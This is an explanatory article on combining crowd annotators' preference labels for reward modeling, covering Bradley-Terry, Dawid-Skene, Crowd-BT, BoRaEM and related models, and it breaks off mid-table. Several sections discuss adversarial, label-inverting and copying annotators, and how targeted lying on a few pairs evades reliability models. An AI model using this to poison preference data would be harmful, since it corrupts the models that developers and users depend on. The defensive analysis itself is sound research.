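# Aggregating human feedback from strategic and adversarial annotators for reward modeling

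## Reward models and the people who label for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A developer samples two answers to the same prompt and asks a person, the annotator, which one is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The annotators' judgments, including their mistakes, affect the language model only through that score.

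Annotators often work for money. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) acknowledges that the model follows the preferences of those contractors, who were paid and worked to OpenAI's instructions. Some annotators are careless. Others may look for the quickest way to get paid, try to push the model in a direction they like, or coordinate with one another. Researchers have developed statistical models that infer each annotator's reliability from the labels, and payment rules that aim to pay the most for honest labels even when nobody knows the correct answer. Both methods have difficulty when annotators agree for bad reasons, or when an honest annotator disagrees with everyone else.

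### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another gave Cyril Ramaphosa as the president as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source, since political positions change. The user preferred the longer answer. A reward model trains on records like this one, which contain a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

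The usual way from such records to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r and assumes that response a beats response b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of 1 means that a wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

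loss = −(average over comparisons of) log σ(r_winner − r_loser).

Suppose ten annotators compare answers a and b, and seven choose a. If d = r_a − r_b is the gap between the two scores, the total loss is −7 log σ(d) − 3 log(1 − σ(d)). Its slope, 10σ(d) − 7, is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the pooled labels give a gap of d = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. If one of the seven switches to b, the gap falls by about half, to ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41, and if two do, it falls to zero. The labels determine only the gap, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. OpenAI set the constant by shifting the scores so that the demonstration answers written by its contractors averaged zero.

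In reward modeling, each response typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with public chatbot rankings, where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. One comparison is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so a neural network computes the score from the text. The simplest version is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Because the score is computed from the text, a reward model can also score responses no one has labeled. An annotator who always favours confident prose therefore raises the score of confident prose even on prompts that annotator never saw.

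### What pooling takes for granted

Fitting one set of scores to everyone's labels assumes that annotators are interchangeable, that their errors are independent, and that they report honestly. Sun and colleagues show where the first two assumptions enter. In their derivation, each response has one fixed true score. An annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two scores and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases is a fresh draw from a standard logistic distribution that is the same for every annotator, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Sun and colleagues also assume, without saying so, that the annotator reports this choice honestly.

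Real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry annotators with different scores cannot in general be written as a single Bradley-Terry model. In one of its examples, a third of annotators strongly prefer long summaries (4 points, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third prefer short ones just as strongly, and a third slightly prefer medium (1 point, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each average 4/3 points and medium ones average 1, but pooled comparisons narrowly rank medium first. This happens because a comparison records which summary won and very little about how strongly the annotator preferred it.

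The assumption that annotators make mistakes independently looks less safe than it did a few years ago. Collecting more labels averages out independent mistakes, but not shared ones. Ten labels copied from one source carry only as much information as one, but the loss counts them as ten. Chatbots are an obvious shared source. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found suspected chatbot use ranging from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, in surveys of 250 paid respondents in 2025. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers. Of 100 with such experience, 44 had seen chatbot-written responses, and about a third of those 44 had noticed similar answers from different workers. Both studies concern written answers. Choosing between two responses takes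 one click, so annotators have less reason to ask a chatbot, but a click also leaves no text to inspect for signs of one.

### Signal and report

The honesty assumption relies on a distinction economists make between signals and reports. An annotator's signal is their actual judgment after looking at the two responses, and their report is what they submit, which the reward model trains on.

Sometimes an annotator's label reflects hardly any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions on which they have no opinion. They place annotations on a spectrum from no signal to a stable preference. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency in these data is therefore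 systematic, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not average it out.

An annotator may also rely on a cue that takes almost no effort to get and that many others can see too, such as an answer's length or a chatbot's opinion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that labelers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In the South African example, an annotator who knew nothing about the country could have picked the right answer by choosing the longer one.

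Easy-to-check signals, such as response length, matter most when annotators' pay depends on what other annotators report. If annotators earn more for matching their peers, honest reporting may be an equilibrium, meaning that no annotator gains by changing strategy alone. Always picking the longer response may be another equilibrium, and it takes less work.

### Six kinds of annotator

In this example, a hundred people label one pair of responses. Eighty read both carefully and split 56 to 24 in favour of a. If the other twenty are just as careful and split 14 to 6, the pooled score gap is 0.85, as before. The table gives the gap when those twenty instead all belong to one of six kinds of annotator.

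| The other twenty | Their labels, a to b | Share for a | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: they try, but misreport their own judgment 3 times in 10 | 11.6 to 8.4 on average | 67.6% | 0.74 |
| Low-effort: they click at random | 10 to 10 on average | 66% | 0.66 |
| Paid and strategic: they expect a bonus for agreement and all pick the longer response, b | 0 to 20 | 56% | 0.24 |
| Wanting to steer the model: b has the slant they favour | 0 to 20 | 56% | 0.24 |
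| Adversarial: they want the worse response to win | 0 to 20 | 56% | 0.24 |
| Honest but in a minority: they prefer b | 0 to 20 | 56% | 0.24 |

Noise and random clicking shrink the reward gap between two responses but don't change which one wins. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an inattentive annotator as someone who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a fraction p of careful judgments favours response *a*, a label favours it with probability ηp + (1 − η)/2. A 7 to 3 split in the labels could therefore come from annotators who divide 70 to 30 and always pay attention, or equally well from annotators who divide 90 to 10 and pay attention half the time. In the second case, the gap without the coin flips would be ln 9 ≈ 2.20.

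Strategic annotators care about the payment and have no view on the model. They can inflate a gap as easily as shrink it: if a had been the longer response, their twenty votes would have raised the gap to 1.15. Someone who wants to steer the model may vote for b despite judging a better, because a vote for b pulls the scores towards a product or a political line. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such voting as expected once annotators understand how the developer combines their labels. Adversaries want the model to be worse, and may gladly give up their pay.

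Annotators who honestly hold a minority view can give the same labels as an adversary on every pair. When they do, no calculation on the labels alone can tell them apart, so a filter that removes the adversary also removes the honest annotators. This is the cause of majority bias, the error of treating the larger group's view as correct.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a related result for anonymous labels. An even split on a pair could come from annotators who answer at random, from two firm camps of equal size, or from people who are indifferent but have to choose. Collecting more anonymous labels cannot show which of these is true. Asking the same person twice distinguishes the camps from random answering, because members of a camp always repeat their answer and random annotators contradict themselves half the time. Letting people abstain reveals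 indifference. But repeated questions cannot distinguish a determined adversary from a sincere dissenter, since both answer consistently. Telling them apart requires information from outside the labels, such as who the annotators are or what they stand to gain.

Honest disagreement is common enough to matter. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed and both crowd workers agreed, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In those cases, the minority view belongs to whichever group the developer hired fewer of.

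*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic tool flagged about 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used human-labeled dataset, as possibly noisy. Tools of this type flag labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability, so the noise rates they produce can include unpopular opinions as well as accidental errors.

### Scoring, paying and combining

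Writing on the subject often fails to distinguish between scoring annotators, paying them and combining their labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues separate scoring from paying. They first ask how a company can measure an annotator's commitment, then what contract to base on that measurement. One of their measures has the annotator label some pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match. This detects coin-flipping well, since a coin-flipper's labels match only half the time. But it is a flawed basis for pay, because an annotator who always picks the longer response matches every time.

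When combining labels, a developer can give more weight to annotators whom a statistical model rates as reliable, but the rating does not predict how they will behave once they learn of the weights. A bonus for accuracy or for agreement with peers may do little to sway an annotator who mainly wants to influence the model. For that annotator, the combining rule itself has to remove the gain from lying. A method that solves one of these problems well may be useless for the others, and a claim that a method "handles strategic annotators" means little unless one knows whether they want money or influence.

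### Questions with and without a correct answer

The question of who is president of South Africa has a correct answer on any given date. If annotators split 7 to 3 on it, some of them are wrong, and whoever collects the labels can in principle find out which ones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points to a large literature on "epistemic democracy", the use of voting to settle questions of fact. The best-known result in that literature is that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

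When annotators split 7 to 3 on whether a summary should be long or short, they differ in preference, and the three have made no error that a larger sample could correct. However much data the developer collects, they must still decide whether to follow the majority, average how strongly people feel, or build different models for different users.

Most comparisons mix the two. The Ramaphosa answer was more accurate than its rival, but also longer and more cautious, and an annotator could prefer it for any of these reasons. Methods that assume a hidden correct answer are well justified for the factual part of such a judgment but much less so for the rest.

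### One label per pair

All of this would be easier with many labels on each pair. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, yet *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that most comparisons had a single labeler because of cost. Many later datasets are no better. According to Jha, PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item, and another popular dataset, HelpSteer2, contains combined scores with no record of who gave them. Even when several labels exist, researchers may discard them for realism. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on one randomly chosen label out of MultiPref's four "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an exception, the Community Alignment dataset, which includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people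 annotated.

When each pair gets only one label, a pair that would split annotators 7 to 3 looks the same as one that would split them 10 to 0. A rule that pays annotators for agreeing with each other has no second label to compare. A statistical model of reliability can only compare an annotator's labels with scores fitted to other people's labels on other pairs, which again assumes that everyone shares one scale.

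A second or third label helps less than one might hope. In MultiPref the two experts disagree on half the pairs, so the tie-breaking rule determines the "expert majority" on those pairs. Jha found that experts and crowd named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on that rule. If 70% of a population prefers a to b, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators will still choose b about 22% of the time, even if all of them are careful and honest.

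## Estimating each annotator's reliability from the labels

When several people label the same pairs, the pattern of their agreement gives evidence about who is accurate, even if nobody knows the right answers. Careful annotators tend to agree because they are responding to the same thing, while someone who clicks at random agrees with each of them about half the time. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method based on this idea for medical records, where the people who record a patient's response make mistakes and the true response may be unavailable. Their model remains the usual starting point for crowdsourced labels.

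### Hidden answers and confusion matrices

In the Dawid-Skene model, every item has a hidden true label, which is t with probability π_t, and every annotator j has a confusion matrix C_j. The entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that annotator j reports k when the true label is t. An ideal annotator's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere (*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, 2024).

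With two possible labels, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", an annotator's confusion matrix has two free parameters: how often the annotator is right when the first response is better, and how often when the second is. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this the two-coin model. The simpler one-coin model uses a single accuracy p for both cases. The two-coin model can identify an annotator who always picks the first response, because that person is right 100% of the time in one case and 0% in the other. The one-coin model gives the same person an accuracy of about 0.5, so it can't distinguish them from someone who picks at random.

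*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the model assumes each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that their answers depend on an item only through its true label, so no item is harder than another. The model also assumes that annotators' errors are independent given the true label, which is false when annotators copy one another.

### From accuracies to votes

Suppose for now that the accuracies are known, and that a and b are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. In the one-coin model, an annotator of accuracy p reports a with probability p if a is better and with probability 1 − p if b is. A vote for a therefore multiplies the odds in favour of a by p/(1 − p), and a vote for b divides them by the same factor. Because errors are independent, the factors from different annotators multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

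log-odds that a is better = (sum of w_j over those who chose a) − (sum of w_j over those who chose b), where w_j = ln(p_j / (1 − p_j)).

The best way to combine the labels is a weighted vote. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) derives the same kind of voting rule from the general Dawid-Skene model. An annotator who is right with probability p = 0.5 gets zero weight, so random guesses don't affect the result. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, so a vote from someone who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the other response.

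For example, one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 might choose a, while two with an accuracy of 0.6 choose b. The first annotator's weight is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. The other two have weights of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. A majority vote would choose b, but the log-odds in favour of a are 2.20 − 0.81 ≈ 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.8.

### Learning the accuracies and the answers together

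In practice the developer knows neither the accuracies nor the answers. Either one would make the other easy to work out. Expectation-maximization (EM) exploits this by going back and forth between them. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write out the steps for preference labels:

1. Start from a rough guess, such as the majority label on each pair, and compute each annotator's accuracy against it.
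2. In the expectation step, use the current error rates to compute γ_i(t), the probability that t is the true label of item i. It is proportional to π_t times the product of C_j(t, y_ij) over the annotators who labeled the item, where y_ij is annotator j's label.
3. In the maximization step, recompute the error rates as if these probabilities were fractional counts. The new C_j(t, k) is the sum of γ_i(t) over the items that j labeled k, divided by the sum of γ_i(t) over all the items that j labeled. The new π_t is the average of γ_i(t).
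4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same 100 pairs. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time. On average, all three agree on 34 pairs, Ana is outvoted on 18, and Ben and Cleo are outvoted on 24 each. The one-coin version of EM estimates each annotator's accuracy from these counts alone.

| | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's | Estimated chance that Ana is right when she stands alone |
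|---|---|---|---|
| Start, from majority votes | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| After 1 round | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| After 5 rounds | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| In the end | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

At first, whenever Ana disagrees with both Ben and Cleo, EM rates their label as more likely to be correct. But Ben and Cleo also often disagree with each other, which lowers their estimated reliability in every round, and after five rounds EM rates Ana's label as more likely. Her estimated reliability takes a few hundred more rounds to get close to 0.9, which fits the description of EM as "slow but sure" in Dawid and Skene's abstract.

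A round of EM never makes the observed labels less probable, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody knew in 1979 when the method would converge or whether the labels determine the annotators' error rates. Later researchers proved that the labels do determine the error rates under certain conditions, first for the one-coin model and then, using statistics on how triples of annotators answer, for more than two labels.

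A third annotator helps determine how accurate the other two are. If Ana and Ben agree on 58% of pairs, their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.6, or both could be 0.7, and labeling more pairs would not show which. Adding Cleo, who agrees with Ana on 58% of pairs and with Ben on 52%, leaves two solutions. Ana, Ben and Cleo could have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, or of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 with every true label reversed, since both produce the same counts. EM reaches the solution with higher accuracies because it starts from the majority vote.

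The three rates of agreement could be measured on different pairs, so two labels per pair may be enough if many different combinations of annotators label the same pairs. Agreement can't be measured with only one label per pair.

### From labels to scores

Dawid-Skene treats every pair as a separate question, so knowing that a beats b and b beats c contributes nothing to the comparison of a with c. In *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016) point out that ranking K items this way means classifying K(K − 1)/2 pairs while ignoring how they depend on one another. The model also doesn't account for how close two responses are in quality, so dissenting on two nearly equal responses lowers an annotator's estimated reliability as much as preferring gibberish to a good answer.

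Both problems go away if the hidden quantities are Bradley-Terry scores. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and three co-authors introduced in 2013, combines the Bradley-Terry and Dawid-Skene models. Each annotator s has a number η_s between 0 and 1, and prefers i to j with probability

P(i beats j) = η_s σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − η_s) σ(r_j − r_i).

This is a mixture of the scores and their reverse. The annotator follows the scores at η = 1 and inverts them at η = 0. At η = 1/2 the scores cancel out, so the annotator chooses either option with equal probability.

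The Boltzmann-rational model puts the annotator's parameter inside the logistic function instead:

P(w beats l) = σ(β_s (r_w − r_l)).

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, let β_s range from −1 to 1. An annotator with β_s = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, one with β_s = 0 answers at random, and one with β_s = −1 reliably inverts the scores. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the same formula in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, where they call it HBTL (heterogeneous Bradley-Terry-Luce). They derive it by assuming that each time an annotator looks at an item, the annotator sees its true score plus random noise, which is larger for less accurate annotators.

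The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliability. A Crowd-BT annotator with η = 0.765 and a Boltzmann annotator with β = 0.5 both choose the better response about 62% of the time when the score gap is 1. When the gap is 4, the Crowd-BT annotator does so 76% of the time and the Boltzmann annotator 88%. The Crowd-BT annotator never gets above 76.5%, because they make mistakes at a fixed rate even when the answer is obvious. The Boltzmann annotator struggles with close comparisons but gets obvious ones right. Crowd-BT is therefore the more natural description of someone who sometimes doesn't read the responses, and the Boltzmann model of someone with limited expertise, though real annotators presumably have both problems.

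### Position bias and group bias

A single reliability number cannot represent an annotator with a consistent but irrelevant habit. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, note that Crowd-BT gives someone who always picks the left-hand item an η near 0.5 and so learns nothing from any of that person's answers. Their own model, FactorBT, adds a term for the habit:

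P(i beats j) = q_s σ(r_i − r_j) + (1 − q_s) σ(b_s · x_ij).

In this model, annotator s judges the items with probability q_s. Otherwise, they react to the features x_ij, such as which item is on the left, with personal sensitivities b_s. An annotator who chooses the left item by default only when tired keeps some influence, and the answers they give when tired do less damage.

Bugakova and colleagues tested this on comparisons of how hard text passages are to read, adding simulated workers who always chose the left-hand passage. FactorBT was the only method whose accuracy held steady as the number of simulated workers grew to match the number of real ones. In another test, on search results, half of the added spammers favoured the left and half favoured one search engine. Crowd-BT looked more stable than FactorBT in that test, even though it models neither bias, and they left the reason open.

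BARP (Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons), which Antonio Ferrara and colleagues published in 2024, deals with annotators who favour a group of items:

P(i beats j) = σ((r_i − r_j) + θ_s (g_i − g_j)),

where g is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest. If a is better than b by 1 point but b belongs to a group that the annotator overrates by 1.5 points, the annotator chooses a only 38% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains how this approach differs from FactorBT: the bias changes how the annotator perceives the scores, and the fitted θ_s measures each evaluator's bias towards the group.

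Both models need someone to specify in advance which features are irrelevant. This is easy for screen position but harder for response length, because some annotators choose the longer response out of laziness and others because it answers more of the question. A developer who enters length as a bias feature removes some of the effect of laziness, but also some of the preference for more complete answers.

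### Scale and sign

In the Boltzmann model, the labels depend only on the product β_s (r_w − r_l). Doubling every score and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the scale of the scores. The scale doesn't affect a ranking, but it does affect the training of a language model, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the original model. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention, centring the scores on zero and setting their root-mean-square size to 1.

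The sign is a more serious problem. Multiplying every score and every β by −1 also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it reverses the ranking. Honest annotators with good taste therefore produce the same labels as saboteurs with the opposite taste. Jin and colleagues start every annotator at a positive value and acknowledge that this assumes a trustworthy majority. Shejole and colleagues start everyone at β = 0.8. Neither choice comes from the labels. If most of the labels are inverted, or if the majority is honest but wrong, the method adopts the majority's ranking and gives negative reliabilities to the people who were right.

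Doing better requires some outside information, such as a set of questions with known answers or a few annotators whom the developer has reason to trust. Even a rough fact about the data can help. In *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), chatbot users choose between answers from two models, A and B. As with the inattentive annotators in the first section, the clicks alone are ambiguous. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be paying attention all the time, if A is better 60% of the time, or only 20% of the time, if A is always better. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to find out how often A is better. The user's attentiveness can then be calculated from the clicks.

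### Fitting the model with BoRaEM

Fitting a Boltzmann-rational model involves estimating scores and reliabilities together. Because the model multiplies the two inside a logistic function, the likelihood can have more than one peak. Jin and colleagues alternate between small gradient steps on the scores and on the reliabilities. Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, uses EM to replace the small steps with exact solutions.

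It relies on an identity for the logistic function. Write g = β_s (r_w − r_l) for the scaled gap in one comparison. Then

σ(g) = ½ e^(g/2) × (the average of e^(−ωg²/2) over ω),

where ω is an artificial random variable with a Pólya-Gamma distribution. Nothing in the world corresponds to ω. Its use is that, for any fixed value of ω, the logarithm of the expression is g/2 − ωg²/2 plus a constant, which is a simple quadratic. In the expectation step, BoRaEM replaces ω in each comparison by its expected value under the current estimates,

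κ = tanh(g/2) / (2g), or 1/4 when g = 0.

In the maximization step it maximises the resulting quadratic, alternating between the reliabilities and the scores. With the scores fixed, each annotator's reliability has a closed formula. Let d be the current score of the response that the annotator chose minus the score of the response they rejected. Then

β_s = ½ Σd / Σκd²,

where the sums run over that annotator's comparisons. Annotators who usually choose the higher-scoring response have a positive Σd and so a positive β. In the software, a prior adds 1 to the denominator. Suppose an annotator who currently has β = 0.8 has made three comparisons, with d = 1, 2 and −1. The formula gives 0.77 without the prior and 0.43 with it. After thirty comparisons in the same proportions, the prior pulls the estimate down only to 0.71. The prior guards against wild estimates, but it also means that BoRaEM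 treats a careful newcomer as somewhat random until they have labeled more.

With the reliabilities fixed, the best scores solve the linear system H r = b. Each item's score is a weighted average of its opponents' scores plus a correction based on b_j, which is half the total β of the annotators who chose item j minus half the total β of those who rejected it. A vote from an annotator with negative β therefore counts against the item it favours. The method can be checked on ten annotators with β fixed at 1 who split 7 to 3, as in the first section. If the scores start equal, the gap between them is 0.80 after the first round and 0.84 after the second, and in later rounds it approaches ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85, the ordinary Bradley-Terry answer.

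Shejole and colleagues prove that, in each round's maximization step, any local optimum of the quadratic problem lies within a bounded distance of the global one, so alternating between β and r is unlikely to go badly wrong there. The bound depends on how well a single product of reliabilities and scores can fit that round's targets, and it may be loose. For the algorithm as a whole, the guarantee is only that the likelihood rises from round to round and that the estimates approach a stationary point, which need not be the best fit or match the true reliabilities and scores.

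The theorem's conditions are also far from practice, so the case for BoRaEM rests on its experiments. The theorem requires all scores to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the best item beats the worst at most 55% of the time, while the software scales the scores to a typical size of 1. No annotator's comparisons may form a loop, such as a with b, b with c and c with a. The number of comparisons must also exceed a constant times the number of annotators times the number of items. For FaceAge, the larger of the two real datasets in the tests, that product is about 37.4 million, roughly 150 times the number of comparisons available.

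### How much it helps

In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs, choosing the older of two faces. In the Passage dataset, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of the difficulty of 472 texts. The independent ground truth is actual age for FaceAge and standardised reading level for Passage. The table gives Kendall's tau between the estimated and true rankings. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other.

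| Model | FaceAge | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.5754 | 0.3407 |
| BARP | 0.5769 | 0.3435 |
| FactorBT | 0.5785 | 0.3676 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.5787 | **0.3779** |
| HBTL | 0.5793 | 0.3688 |
| BoRaEM | **0.5795** | 0.3698 |

On FaceAge, modelling the annotators helps very little, and BoRaEM orders only 0.2 percentage points more of the pairs correctly than plain Bradley-Terry. One likely reason is that the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed golden questions, in this case pairs of faces with a large age difference, so few unreliable workers remained. On Passage the gain is larger, and Crowd-BT is the most accurate. BoRaEM and HBTL get nearly identical results because they fit the same model, but BoRaEM is faster, taking 6.6 seconds on FaceAge compared with 83 for HBTL.

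The benefit of these models is clearest when many annotators are bad. Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44.4% of all annotators. The spammers clicked at random, always chose the same side, or inverted the right answer, and one test mixed all three types. BoRaEM and HBTL were the most robust, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley-Terry and BARP deteriorated badly. Jin and colleagues had found much the same in simulations where three of nine annotators inverted their answers. In one setting, plain Bradley-Terry reached a tau of 0.44 and HBTL reached 0.85.

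These spammers are relatively easy to handle, though, because they make up less than half of the annotators, so the assumption about the sign holds, and they follow fixed rules without adapting to the method. An annotator who inverts every answer even helps, because once the method has estimated a negative β for them, each inverted label is as informative as an honest one. A saboteur who answers honestly on most pairs and lies on the few that matter would be much harder to find.

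Sparse data also causes trouble, because every annotator adds a parameter and a poorly estimated parameter can do more harm than treating all annotators alike. In Shejole and colleagues' simulations without inverted annotators, BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT did worse than plain Bradley-Terry when there were few comparisons. In Jin and colleagues' sparsest simulations, each annotator labeled about a fifth of the possible comparisons. In one of these settings, HBTL's average tau fell from 0.81 to 0.71 when a third of the annotators were adversarial, and its standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.38. This spread suggests that HBTL usually found roughly the right ranking but occasionally found its reverse.

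### Attaching reliabilities to a neural reward model

All these models estimate a separate score for each item, and in both real datasets the average item appeared in about 50 comparisons. Preference data for language models are too thin for that, so a neural network computes the scores, as it does for plain Bradley-Terry, and each annotator keeps a single extra parameter. The loss becomes

loss = −(average over comparisons of) log σ(β_s (r_winner − r_loser)),

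and training adjusts the network and the β values together. On a pair with equal scores, an annotator with β = 0.2 pulls the scores apart a fifth as hard as one with β = 1. The scale and sign still need fixing, for instance by holding the average β at 1.

Another option is to keep the Dawid-Skene form and use the network's prediction as the prior in the expectation step. If the network predicts an 80% chance that response a is better, and an annotator of accuracy 0.6 chooses b, the log-odds for a fall from 1.39 to 0.98 and its probability to 73%. The network then trains on that 73% instead of treating b as certainly better.

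Either way, data with one label per pair becomes usable, because the network carries information from one pair to another. But reliability then means agreement with whatever the network has learned from everyone else. If most annotators favour long answers, the network will learn to score them higher, and someone who carefully picks short correct answers will look unreliable. Shejole and colleagues did not try BoRaEM on language-model data, and list a version for RLHF as future work.

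Huang and colleagues estimated annotators' reliability first and trained afterwards. They ran Dawid-Skene with three labels (one response, the other, or a tie) on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 annotators, and dropped every pair whose most probable hidden label was a tie. They gave the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agreed, although an evenly contested pair still counted more than half as much as a unanimous one. They trained language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

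With Llama-3-8B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Using the weights without the estimated labels gave Llama 42.5%, so most of its gain came from the labels. But estimating labels also discards pairs that tie, and the share of ties rose from 12% under simple averaging to 29%. Part of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out contested pairs, regardless of who labeled them. Filtering by the annotators' own stated confidence, which requires no model of reliability, reached 45.2%, but it achieved much less of the improvement on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.

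The reliability scores call for caution. Huang and colleagues average an annotator's accuracy over the three possible true labels, so someone who never reports a tie cannot score above 2/3, however well they judge. The average score on MultiPref was 0.65. Scores below 0.4 mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few pairs, so they reflect sparse data more than carelessness. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were a person. Training still improved in most comparisons, which makes it harder to credit the gains to knowing which people are reliable. Huang and colleagues also say that the hidden "true preference" is a statistical device for combining conflicting labels and need not be an objectively correct answer. The calculation is the same either way and counts dissent as error.

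Cai and Li's method estimates a chatbot user's reliability only from how often they prefer the stronger of two models, so it needs neither repeated labels nor a model of the text. If attentive users choose the stronger model 74% of the time, they pick it about 37 times in 50 comparisons. A random clicker picks it about 25 times, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the method can separate most attentive users from random ones. Cai and Li simulated 400 such users, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices, and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. Training on their labels instead of everyone's raised the model's win rate over its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points. The filter gave no improvement when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and random users then favour each side equally often. Real users may also have sincere reasons to prefer the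 weaker model, such as its shorter answers, and this method would classify them as inattentive.

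## Adversarial annotators and copied labels

An annotator who inverts every label does little harm to a reliability model, because the model can recover the information by giving that annotator a negative weight. The same is true of several inverters, as long as honest annotators outnumber them. If the inverters are the larger group, training can converge to the reversed reward. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), which also uses negative weights, acknowledges this limitation in its own method.

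Inverted labels are informative because they still depend on which response is better. Labels copied from a shared list may not depend on this, and a model that assumes annotators make errors independently can wrongly infer that the copied labels are correct.

### Three copies of one list

Suppose seven annotators label the same pairs. Four judge independently and are each right 80% of the time. The other three copy their answers from the same list, which someone made up without reading the responses, so the list is right half the time. The one-coin Dawid-Skene model can fit these labels in two ways.

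In one explanation, the list is the truth. The three copiers then have an accuracy of 1, and the four honest annotators, who match the list half the time, have an accuracy of 0.5. The average log-likelihood per pair is

ln 0.5 + 3 ln 1 + 4 ln 0.5 = 5 ln 0.5 ≈ −3.47,

where the first term is for the hidden answer, a or b with equal probability.

In the correct explanation, the honest annotators have an accuracy of 0.8 and the copiers 0.5. The copiers contribute 3 ln 0.5 ≈ −2.08. For the honest annotators, the model adds up the probability of their labels under both possible answers:

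| Split among the four | Possible patterns | Probability of each pattern | How often the split occurs |
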